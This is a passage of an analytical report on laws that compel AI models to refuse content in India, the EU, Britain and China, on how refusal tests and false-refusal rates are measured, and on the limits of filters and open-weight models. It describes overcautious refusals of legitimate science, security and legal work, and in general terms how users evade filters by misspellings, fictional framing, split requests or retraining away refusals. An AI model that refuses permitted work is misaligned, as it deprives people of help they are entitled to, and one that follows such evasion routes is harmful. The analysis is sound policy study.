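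Rule 3(3), which covers companies that offer tools for making synthetic media, comes closest to compelling refusals. According to the Indian law firm JSA (2026), these companies must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to ensure that users cannot create or share synthetic media that breaks any applicable law. This wording combines two standards, so if an unlawful video gets through, the company can argue that its measures were reasonable, and the government can argue that the rule required them to prevent it.

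*Rules to regulate AI generated content notified* reports that the rules name some prohibited categories, including content that depicts people or events falsely and deceptively. A model often can't recognise such content from the request alone. For example, a video of a minister announcing a resignation may be satire or fraud, depending on where the user posts it and with what caption. The rules also refer generally to applicable law, which is as open to interpretation as the "letter and spirit" that India's Supreme Court told search engines to respect.

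The definition of synthetic media is narrower. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* explains that it covers realistic pictures, video and sound, but not text. It also excludes routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment and compression. JSA notes that the ministry added these exclusions after consultation raised concerns about overreach. The exclusions allow a company to let ordinary edits through, but these accounts of the rules mention no penalty for a company that blocks them.

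### The European ban

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited AI practices. The first forbids anyone to market or use an AI system that generates realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, later than the other prohibitions in Article 5, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

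A provider can break the ban in two ways. The simpler is to market a system intended for making such material, as "nudification" apps are. A provider of a general image model breaks it only if all of the following are true:

- The system's design or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

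The word "reproducible" presumably means that a regulator applying Article 5 would need to show that the method works repeatedly, not just present one anomalous image. In Amsterdam, by contrast, Offlimits refuted xAI's claims with a single video and a few pictures.

The regulation's preamble lists refusal training among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data, filters and limits on use. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. The article itself uses a stricter phrase, "reliably prevent". Judges can use a preamble to interpret the articles but not to override them, so a provider whose filter still fails occasionally has a good argument that it complies, but can't be certain a court would agree. The provider will also need test results to show that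 its safeguards "demonstrably" work, and the regulation does not set a pass mark.

Providers of open-weight models receive some allowance, because the duty to correct misuse depends on how the provider released the system, with open-source release given as an example. Someone who retrains a published model to undress people has probably made a significant technical modification, so the original developer would not be responsible for the result. It is less clear whether loading a small add-on, like the ones users shared in the Hangzhou Ultraman case, counts as one.

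The ban is narrower than the Amsterdam order, which prohibited sexual images that even partly undress someone. It applies only if the image shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it would not generally cover an edit that puts a clothed woman in a bikini. The preamble also excludes cartoonish bodies, virtual try-on of clothes, and medical simulations to which the patient has consented. Providers may allow the excluded content, but a provider that refuses all of it to be safe does not violate Article 5.

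### Britain's offences

In British law, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, a definition that appears broad enough to include a model's parameters. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and directors who consented to the offence or connived at it are liable along with the company.

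The prosecution needs to prove only that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was for that use. It does not need to prove what the maker intended. An app advertised as undressing women plainly qualifies. An ordinary photo editor probably doesn't, though it might if its maker knew many customers used it that way and did nothing about it.

A supplier has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the creation of such images without the subject's consent. A Californian judge used the same phrase in the isoHunt order, where the worst outcome was contempt. Under the Act, the defendant has to produce the evidence and its managers could go to prison. A cautious company would therefore refuse many lawful edits, since the Act doesn't penalise it for refusing them.

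Under Section 99, an internet provider that merely transmits such a generator commits no offence. A host also commits no offence if it did not know that a user had uploaded one and removes it promptly on finding out. This applies notice and takedown to the generator instead of the image.

A separate offence, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, covers AI tools for generating child sexual abuse images. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence targets people who optimise ordinary models for this purpose, for example by training them on abuse images or on one child's likeness. One anonymous web page linked to models built to imitate 128 named victims. The government states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", so it does not require the company whose general model an offender adapted to make that model refuse requests.

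The Act's treatment of chatbots is less clear. When it became law on 29 April, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that chatbots were "set to be brought into scope" of the illegal-content rules in Britain's Online Safety Act, which suggests a further step was needed. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes a harsher measure, a new criminal offence of developing or offering chatbots that generate certain content. The difference matters to providers because rules on illegal content mainly concern whether a company's systems are adequate, while a criminal offence could depend on what the chatbot produced.

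### China's two question banks

China's standard is GB/T 45654-2025, issued in April 2025 and in effect since 1 November that year (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The "T" marks it as recommended, so it is not binding by itself. But according to its introduction, it supports the registration and testing of AI services able to shape public opinion, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies that would have to pass the test helped draft the standard.

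The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated both. The 2024 version already called for a keyword library, a bank of general test questions and a refusal test. The 2025 standard moved these and the pass marks for refusals from the main text to an appendix "for reference".

The standard's appendices list 31 risks. Eight are political or moral, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The standard also describes three banks of questions.

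| Bank | Minimum size | Subjects | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 marked by software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk, on both |
| Must refuse | 500 | The 17 political, moral and discrimination risks, with at least 20 questions on each | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Must answer | 500 | China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs, and gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each | 300 | At most 5% refused |

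A useless model that refused every question would score 100% on the first two banks, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks. It would fail the third bank, where it may refuse at most 5% of the questions. A model that refused at random could not meet both refusal limits either. To pass, a model has to distinguish questions it should refuse from questions it should answer.

The drafters also chose permitted subjects that test that ability well, because they are close to the prohibited ones. The bank of prohibited questions covers incitement against the socialist system and ethnic hatred, while the bank of permitted questions covers China's system and ethnicity. A filter that blocked every question containing "ethnic minority" would fail the test on permitted questions, just as India's ban on "prenatal diagnostic" would have failed a test that included patients' questions.

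The main text goes further than the appendix. It requires services to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously induce illegal or "unhealthy" content, and to answer all others. The Indian, European and British rules contain no such duty to answer.

This duty protects less speech than it seems to. The model must answer a question about China's political system, but an answer that harms the national image fails the general content test. A stock paragraph of official praise would pass both tests. The standard also doesn't define refusal, so an evasive reply might count as an answer. Researchers' measurements of how often Chinese models refuse political questions in practice are a better guide to what users experience.

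An exception for specialised models oddly turns a limit on false refusals into a requirement to refuse more questions. The developer of a model built for one field may leave irrelevant subjects out of its must-answer bank, but those subjects then move to the bank of questions the model must refuse. A medical chatbot whose developer dropped Chinese history would have to decline questions about the Tang dynasty, though that may be sensible product design.

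Providers should also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly and refresh their question banks monthly. They must monitor what users type and warn them that repeated illegal input will lead to suspension. In the introduction to its translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter parts are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

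The four sets of rules compare as follows.

| Rule | What it mainly prescribes | How well safeguards must work | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Rule 3(3) | Measures aimed at a result | "Reasonable and appropriate", but they must "ensure" prevention | No penalty |
| EU, Article 5 | Measures, for general systems; an outright ban on systems intended for the material | "Reasonable and adequate" to "reliably prevent" | No penalty |
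| UK, section 99 | An outright ban on supply, with a defence based on measures | "All reasonable steps" | No penalty |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Measured results, with detailed procedures for testing | At least 95% of forbidden questions refused | At most 5% of permitted questions refused |

### What a pass proves

A test on a few hundred questions gives only an estimate of how often a model fails. Suppose that the model fails to refuse a forbidden request with probability *p*, and that each question is an independent draw from the forbidden requests people make. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* questions is

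(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*.

A perfect score on a 500-question test is good evidence that a model's failure rate is below about 0.6%, because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. It does not show that the rate is zero. With the Chinese minimum of 300 questions, the upper limit rises to about 1%.

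The Chinese test has a 95% pass mark, which allows 15 failures in 300 questions, or 25 if the tester uses all 500 questions in the smallest permitted bank. The table shows how a model's chance of passing depends on its true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 300 questions | Chance of passing with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 98% | 99% |
| 4% | 85% | 89% |
| 5% | 57% | 55% |
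| 6% | 28% | 20% |
| 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 8% | 3% | Below 1% |

A model that fails 6% of the time exceeds the limit but still passes a 300-question test more than a quarter of the time. The same test rejects a model that fails 4% of the time, which is within the limit, about one time in seven. Adding questions makes both errors less likely, but retesting can make it much more likely that a model over the limit passes. If a company whose model fails 7% of the time could draw a new sample after each rejection, it would have about a 42% chance of passing within five attempts.

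The same arithmetic applies to the must-answer bank, where a failure is a false refusal. An allowance of 5% is generous for a service that handles many such questions, because the service could wrongly refuse 50,000 in every million. Anthropic tuned one of its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations, but that figure is not comparable with the 5%, because most ordinary conversations are unrelated to forbidden subjects and the Chinese bank concentrates on sensitive ones. A legal limit on false refusals would therefore mean very little unless the law also specified the questions.

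### Questions nobody put in the bank

People wrote the test questions, so they are not the random sample of real forbidden requests that the calculation assumed. Drawing 300 at random from a bank of 500 supports statistical conclusions about the other 200, but not about questions outside the bank. If every question in the bank is in plain Mandarin, a perfect score shows little about how the model handles slang, a request disguised as fiction, or a forbidden question spread over ten harmless-looking messages.

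Users look for wordings that a filter misses, and a compliance test can miss the same wordings. Napster's filter would have scored very well on a test of correctly spelled song titles during the weeks when people were finding Elvis under "Elivs". The Guangzhou operator's filter would also have passed a test made up only of requests containing "Ultraman".

Companies can make the problem worse without cheating. The Chinese standard suggests that developers keep a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is good engineering, but if the official test draws on the same questions, the model may have learned those questions rather than the category. An examiner can avoid this by keeping a separate set of questions secret and by having people with no stake in the result write new attacks. Monthly updates help somewhat if the new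 questions are more than rewordings of the old ones.

A test result also applies only to the version tested. The standard calls for providers to repeat their own safety assessment after "important" updates but does not define "important". Developers can change what a model refuses by rewriting the system prompt or moving a classifier's threshold, and they may not consider either change important. Even a repeated test can miss a considerable change. If an update doubled a model's failure rate from 2% to 4%, the expected number of failures on 300 questions would rise from 6 to 12, and both versions would usually pass. A court trying to decide whether Anthropic had "materially" weakened its lyric filters would have the same difficulty with a sample of that size.

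Tests for severe harms require many attempts. To show with the same confidence that a model fails on fewer than one in 100,000 forbidden requests, a tester needs about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Software can send that many text prompts and grade the answers, but in tests for child sexual abuse images, any failure produces an illegal image.

### When the test is a crime

In the United Kingdom it is a crime to create such an image with AI, and the law did not exempt developers checking their own safeguards. The Home Office's November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether a model could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. These companies could not find out when their safeguards failed or verify that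 a fix had worked. xAI gave a similar reason in Amsterdam for not testing some prompts.

Developers can do some testing without making illegal images. They can count how often a model declines written requests, because a refusal at that stage generates nothing. They can also test the handling of intimate images with photographs of consenting volunteers. But the last layer of protection is a filter that examines finished images, and testers can measure it properly only by running it on images it should block, which consent cannot make lawful if they are child abuse images.

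The 2026 Act deals with this by letting ministers create a defence for authorised testers. An earlier version of the bill covered only child abuse image generators. In November 2025 the government extended the power to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, as Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, told the opposition. The memorandum describes how the scheme is meant to work:

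1. Ministers draft regulations that set out the defence, and Parliament has to approve them.
2. The Secretary of State authorises particular people or organisations, without a further vote, and may attach conditions.
3. An authorised tester can then investigate whether a technology is able to produce the prohibited material without committing the listed offences.
4. If a tester breaks the conditions, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations may also make a breach a crime punishable by a fine.

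Testers may have to pay fees to cover the cost of authorising and supervising them. According to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, AI developers are eligible to test, as are charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and reports child abuse images online. In a Lords debate that month, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government said the defence could help a company "identify weaknesses and design out harmful outputs", and promised strict mandatory safeguards.

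The Act as passed only provides the power to set up this scheme, so testers are not protected until the regulations are in force and the Secretary of State has authorised the testers. The Act gives staff of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and anyone assisting them a defence to the nudification-tool offence without an authorisation.

The government had good reasons for caution. A broad exemption for "research" would give offenders an excuse, and a tester's archive of failed tests would be a collection of abuse images that somebody could steal. But requiring authorisation also limits who can check a provider's claims. An unauthorised British charity would run a serious legal risk if it tested a chatbot the way Offlimits tested Grok, so a court might have to depend on the provider's own tests.

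The scheme also only permits testing, and the memorandum contains no duty for developers to apply for permission, test a given number of prompts or publish the results. The reasonable-steps defence for nudification tools may put some pressure on developers to apply, since a company that could have obtained permission to test its filter but never asked would struggle to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps.

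The EU's approach is less detailed. The preamble to its July regulation says that the ban on child abuse generators should not prevent legitimate "red-teaming" (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) to check compliance. It links this to national defences for people who do not act "without right", the phrase EU law uses to allow for police work and similar activities. It also leaves open the possibility of prosecution under ordinary criminal law. A developer testing the same model in two member states must therefore check whether each country's criminal law protects its staff.

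## How accurately can a model refuse one category and nothing else?

The best models now rarely refuse a plainly harmless request or help with a plainly harmful one. They make many more mistakes near the edge of a forbidden category, where a toxicologist's question may look like a poisoner's. Some of those mistakes will remain however good the models become, because the request does not contain the facts that determine whether it is lawful.

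### How researchers count the errors

Early tests of false refusals put alarming words into harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues (2024), had 250 of these questions written by hand, and showed that models often reacted to one word and ignored the rest of the sentence. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2025), had 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Leading models now pass nearly all the classic tests, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026).

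Developers have since moved to private test sets that pair harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects, while outside researchers write specialised questions in fields such as biology. Companies also measure refusals on real traffic. In January 2025, an improved version of an earlier set of classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced those classifiers, and their newest system flagged 0.05% of traffic in its first week. That figure includes correct blocks, so the false refusal rate was at most 0.05%. These classifiers mainly target help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Few conversations come near that category, which helps to keep the rate low.

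Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports both kinds of error: answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The two sets of requests cover the same 16 policy areas in the same seven languages. Anthropic tested each model alone and then with the Claude.ai system prompt, but without the classifiers that run in production.

| Model | Helped with a harmful request, alone | Refused a harmless request, alone | Helped with a harmful request, Claude.ai | Refused a harmless request, Claude.ai |
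|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |

The system prompt reduced Fable 5.1's failures on harmful requests by about 90% and raised its false refusals from zero to 0.34%. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, but here the increase was small. Fable 5.1 also made fewer errors of both kinds than Sonnet 5 on Claude.ai.

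These figures make the models look better than they are in some ways. The requests are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, which leaves out the cases that lawyers would argue about. Each is also a single message. Without the Claude.ai prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer to 99.3% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that might pose a risk, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations on the subject. With the prompt, the second figure rose to 94%.

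In another respect, the figures may overstate Fable 5.1's errors. Many of its failures concerned illegal drugs. In one, it declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely, and the graders counted this as help with a harmful request. Needle exchanges give their clients similar advice. Whether the answer was an error depends on the rule, so a court that wanted to use such figures would first have to decide whether its order prohibited answers like this one.

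### One model, two very different scores

Opus 5 refused 0.47% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test on Claude.ai. On OR-Bench-Hard, a selection of the OR-Bench prompts that models are most likely to refuse, 23.6% of prompts went unanswered. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* divides this figure into 17.4% blocked by a classifier and 6.2% refused by Opus 5 itself.

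Part of the gap comes from the harder questions, but nearly three-quarters of the refusals on OR-Bench-Hard came from a classifier that Anthropic's test left out. A provider could therefore publish an accurate and very low false refusal rate for its model even though its users see many more refusals. Retraining the model would not help those users much, because the classifier would still block their requests.

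The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Some researchers search for stock phrases, such as an apology, at the start of an answer. On a mix of harmless, harmful and controversial prompts, this method gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, and 7.0% for Opus 5. Judging the answers by what they did gave 20.9% and 11.5%. The phrase search therefore made GPT-5 mini look nearly five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5, when the true ratio was less than two. GPT-5 mini often began like a refusal and then answered, while Opus 5 tended to refuse in a conversational way that the search missed.

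### Closer to the line

Biology is a good test of precision because the same techniques can be used for both medicine and weapons. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested a range of leading models on biological research prompts at several levels of risk. Together they refused 30.2% of the prompts, answered 52.8% in full and answered 15.8% in part. Three models refused more than half of the prompts in the lowest-risk tier, which the researchers had written as legitimate research requests. Mistral Large 3, a French model, refused only 0.4% of all prompts.

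That low rate is good only if the model also refuses what it should. *RefusalBench* therefore uses Youden's *J*, the share of forbidden requests that a model refuses minus the share of permitted requests that it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that refuses everything, refuses nothing, or refuses at random scores 0.

*BioFirewall* (2026) provides figures for this kind of calculation. It recorded how often each of three Claude models refused to screen biological sequences, some of which coded for toxins.

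| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxins than Opus 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance, and nearly six times as many of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 always took part, but it allowed every sequence except a harmless one, which it rejected for containing invalid codes. Declining to discuss a sequence is not the same as identifying it as dangerous, but the figures show that two models from one company can differ greatly in how closely their refusals match the danger of the sequences.

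New models do not always get better at both refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that in coding tests about cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more of the legitimate ones. Among the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious ones least often. Both results are for models tested without the production safeguards.

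Determined users still get past refusals, though less often than before. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to defeat its models' cybersecurity refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Ten million requests a day

Small error rates produce many errors on a popular service. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) fall in the forbidden category. A filter that catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest will make 950 correct refusals and about 100,000 false ones each day.

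| False refusal rate | Correct refusals a day | False refusals a day | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | About 100,000 | About 1% |
| 0.05% | 950 | About 5,000 | About 16% |

In general, let *π* be the share of requests that are forbidden, *r* the share of those that the filter refuses, and *f* the share of permitted requests that it refuses. The share of refusals that are correct is

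*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Half of the refusals are correct when *πr* equals (1 − *π*)*f*. With the numbers above, *f* would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one permitted request in 10,500. Catching every forbidden request would hardly change the share of refusals that are correct, because it would add only 50 correct refusals a day.

A provider with this filter would still let through about 50 forbidden requests every day. Under a strict order, a daily penalty like the one for Grok would push the provider to lower the classifier's threshold and accept a higher *f*.

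The example treats every permitted request as equally likely to be wrongly refused, which is unrealistic. A filter for biological weapons would not refuse a request for a pancake recipe. Suppose instead that one permitted request in 200 concerns a neighbouring subject and that all the false refusals fall on those requests. At an overall false refusal rate of 0.05%, the filter would refuse 5,000 of about 50,000 such requests, a rate of 10% for people who work in the neighbouring field.

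### Who gets refused

Fable 5's launch in June 2026 is a real example of this concentration. An Anthropic manager told Axios that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. A second tester, Vals AI, counted refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. People who used Fable 5 for other subjects might hardly have noticed the safeguards.

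Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks sharply in August but continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's rule is meant to cover this work, so the remaining blocks are not strictly false refusals, though the distinction makes little difference to a virologist with a harmless project. It matters to a legislator, who can reduce false refusals by demanding a better classifier but can reduce blocks on harmless work that the rule covers only by writing a narrower rule.

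Security researchers are in a similar position. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for weaknesses in source code, the form of a program that people write. The company blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often have only the compiled version. It accepts that some people have innocent reasons for such searches. A hospital, for example, might depend on old software whose source code is lost. Fable 5.1 also blocks some purely defensive work, such as fixing a known flaw. It does this less often than Fable 5 did but more often than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

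Lawyers and judges have to discuss crimes to do their jobs. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, which suits confidential casework, and found that a criminal-law context made them refuse harmless questions more often. Stating that the user had official authority could increase refusals further. The paper notes a similar surprising result in cybersecurity research, where models refused more requests that mentioned explicit authorisation. In both fields, honest users may be refused more often if they explain why they are asking.

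The evidence on people in distress is more encouraging. With the Claude.ai prompt, Fable 5.1 refused 0.17% of harmless requests about child safety and 0.45% of those about suicide and self-harm, close to its overall rate of 0.34%. Anthropic's reviewers also found that it often directed people to support for abuse survivors. But Anthropic wrote or chose these requests, and a survivor's account may be more graphic and less tidy than a test question. Nobody seems to have published how often models wrongly refuse survivors, doctors or nurses in practice.

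### Facts that are missing from the request

A model has a large advantage over a word list because it processes the whole sentence. It can classify "prenatal diagnostic test for Down's syndrome" as a medical query, which India's list of phrases could not do. Earlier messages also help, since a question about untraceable poisons is less concerning after three chapters of a detective novel than after an hour of complaints about a neighbour.

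All of this helps only if the text of harmful requests differs from the text of harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about how a poison works, and ten of them intend to hurt someone. A filter that uses only the question's text must treat them all alike, so it either wrongly refuses 990 people or helps the ten. A better model cannot reduce one of these errors without increasing the other. A company that pays a penalty for helping each of the ten, but none for refusing the 990, will refuse everyone, as the penalty threshold predicts.

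The provider needs information from outside the request. It may have some about the user, and OpenAI uses such information to set stricter limits for people it considers high risk or under 18. These limits rely on a guess about the person instead of the request, so an adult who seems young or a researcher whose account looks suspicious will be wrongly refused more often than before.

Profession is easier to check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes verification programmes through which organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the version of the model with looser safeguards. Verification is much better evidence than a prompt saying that the user is a doctor. Models also respond inconsistently to such claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify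 somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, whereas such claims made the small models in the legal study more reluctant. But applying for verification takes time and requires people to give up their anonymity, which suits a pharmaceutical company better than a student or someone hiding from an abusive partner.

Checking the user does not help when the missing fact concerns somebody else. Under the Amsterdam order, xAI needs to know where the person in a photograph lives and whether they consented, and it could know its customer's name, age and job without knowing either. To find out, it would have to identify a stranger from a picture and contact them, which would raise serious privacy problems.

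Intent is the hardest to establish, because no register records it and it can change after the conversation. A person may ask about a drug out of curiosity and misuse the answer a year later. A law that punishes users can still make intent decisive, because a court can hear evidence about what the user did, whereas a model has to decide within seconds, before the user has acted.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

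In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". That December, Benj Edwards of Ars Technica listed several other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier invented serious accusations against both men, and Hood had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation.

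No court had ordered the block. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write the name again. That mistake does not explain why other names were blocked. A fixed filter on the names of people who had complained would fit what users saw, and would be an understandable response to a model that could not reliably distinguish true statements about them from false ones.

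Such a filter prevents defamation effectively but extremely imprecisely. It blocks every false accusation that uses the name, along with every true statement about the same person and every statement about anyone else who shares the name. Users could not get ChatGPT to summarise Turley's published work or tidy up a contact list that included a Brian Hood. If a court ordered a provider to stop its chatbot from repeating the accusation against the invented Councillor Berg, blocking her name would be the quickest way to comply, but it would also prevent her constituents from asking the chatbot how she voted.

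### Questions about Chinese politics

Chinese chatbots are the best available example of refusals under a national law, because Chinese rules on generative AI prohibit broad kinds of political content. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate than those of the other models.

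Promptfoo, an American company that makes AI testing software, reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 refused a much higher share, about 85%, of the company's 1,360 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China. The two results are compatible because Promptfoo deliberately collected prompts likely to trigger refusals. Neither percentage is a false refusal rate as this report uses the term, because the Chinese rules may cover some of the refused questions. An outside researcher would need an authoritative reading of the law to say which refusals it required.

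It is also hard to show that the law caused them. Chinese websites have removed discussion of many political events for decades, so a model trained on Chinese text may know little about those events. Companies may make their models refuse more than the law requires, out of caution or for commercial reasons. The models also differ in age and quality.

Deliberate restriction is the most likely cause of many refusals, although missing data may well explain some of the inaccurate answers. Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on less sensitive questions, which a general difference in quality would not explain. The Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if training data mattered, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. A model that simply lacked information would also be more likely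 to give a vague or mistaken answer than to refuse.

They do not separate the refusals the law requires from those that nervous companies add. Ideally, a researcher would compare the same model before and after a change in the rules, or a company's domestic version with one it sells abroad. China's 5% limit on refusals of permitted questions should restrain excessive caution, but only on the subjects in the test bank.

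### What theory rules out

Two theoretical results suggest that a filter would still make some errors even with unlimited effort. David Glukhov, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no program can correctly judge every possible output by its meaning. An output may be a computer program, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. They also pointed out that answers that are acceptable individually may be impermissible in combination, so a filter that checks each answer separately can miss them.

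The argument assumes that the model can produce any text and that the filter must classify all of it correctly. Neither assumption fits an order about song lyrics, where the forbidden outputs resemble lyrics on a known list. Virus scanners are subject to the same mathematical limit and still catch many viruses. The result therefore means that no filter on a general-purpose model can be guaranteed perfect, which supports what xAI told the Amsterdam court about 100% compliance, but it does not establish how close to perfect a filter can get.

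In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch and colleagues studied filters that sit outside the model and proved that, for some models, no efficient prompt filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also described a setting in which filtering outputs is just as intractable. The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as experts believe. Roughly speaking, a filter with less computing power than the model it guards may be unable to interpret text that the model can.

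This worst-case result shows that such models and prompts exist, not that ordinary users will come across them. The practical lesson is to look inside the model, and developers have begun to do so. The latest system from Cunningham and colleagues begins with a "linear probe", a simple classifier that reads the model's internal calculations instead of only its text. A court that ordered a company to attach an outside filter to somebody else's model, as the Guangzhou operator had to do, would be requiring the weaker kind of filter.

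### Models that anyone can run

An order against a provider works because the provider runs the model. The provider keeps the classifiers and system prompt on its own computers and can change them quickly. A developer who publishes a model's parameters doesn't have to include the classifiers or system prompt. The trained refusals are part of the parameters, but anyone who downloads the model can train it further.

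DeepSeek published the parameters of R1, which allowed others to modify the model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer the political questions R1 refused. Chinese rules still applied to DeepSeek's own service in China, but not to Perplexity's version. Perplexity's aim was to provide accurate information, but someone else could retrain the model to remove refusals that protect people.

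Developers know they cannot control how people use open-weight models. OpenAI published two such models for sorting content according to a written policy and recommended against using them as chatbots. It tested their safety as chatbots anyway, because it could not prevent that use. A court could order a developer to stop distributing a model or to release a more cautious version, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

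How much this weakens an order depends on how good and convenient the open alternative is. If a free model writes song lyrics as well as Claude does, a fan whom Claude refuses can switch to it, as Napster's users moved to Kazaa. The music publishers would then gain little beyond keeping Claude from competing with them. If the forbidden task needs an unusually capable model, an order against the few companies that have one may work until an open model can do the task too.

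Convenience matters more to casual users than to determined ones. Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days because anyone on X could request one beneath another person's photograph. Open image models already existed, but most people had not bothered to install one. An order against xAI could therefore prevent most of those images without affecting open models. It would do much less for a woman whose former partner was willing to spend an evening setting up a model. To reach that partner, the law has to target the sites that distribute such tools, as Britain's new offence of supplying them does, or target the partner directly.

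## Do free-speech rights limit a duty to refuse?

A law that makes a model refuse requests can stop people from saying or learning lawful things, so it may conflict with constitutional rights to free expression. The nearest precedents concern search suggestions in Germany and France, and internet filters in American libraries. xAI has challenged a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for making fake nude images, but the reported rulings deal only with whether the state may enforce the law while the case is pending.

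### Whose speech is it?

A provider can argue that it decides what its model writes, much as a publisher decides what to print. A user may also be speaking through the model, as when a cartoonist asks it to draw a minister. Someone who only asks a question can rely on the right to receive information, which American and European law both recognise.

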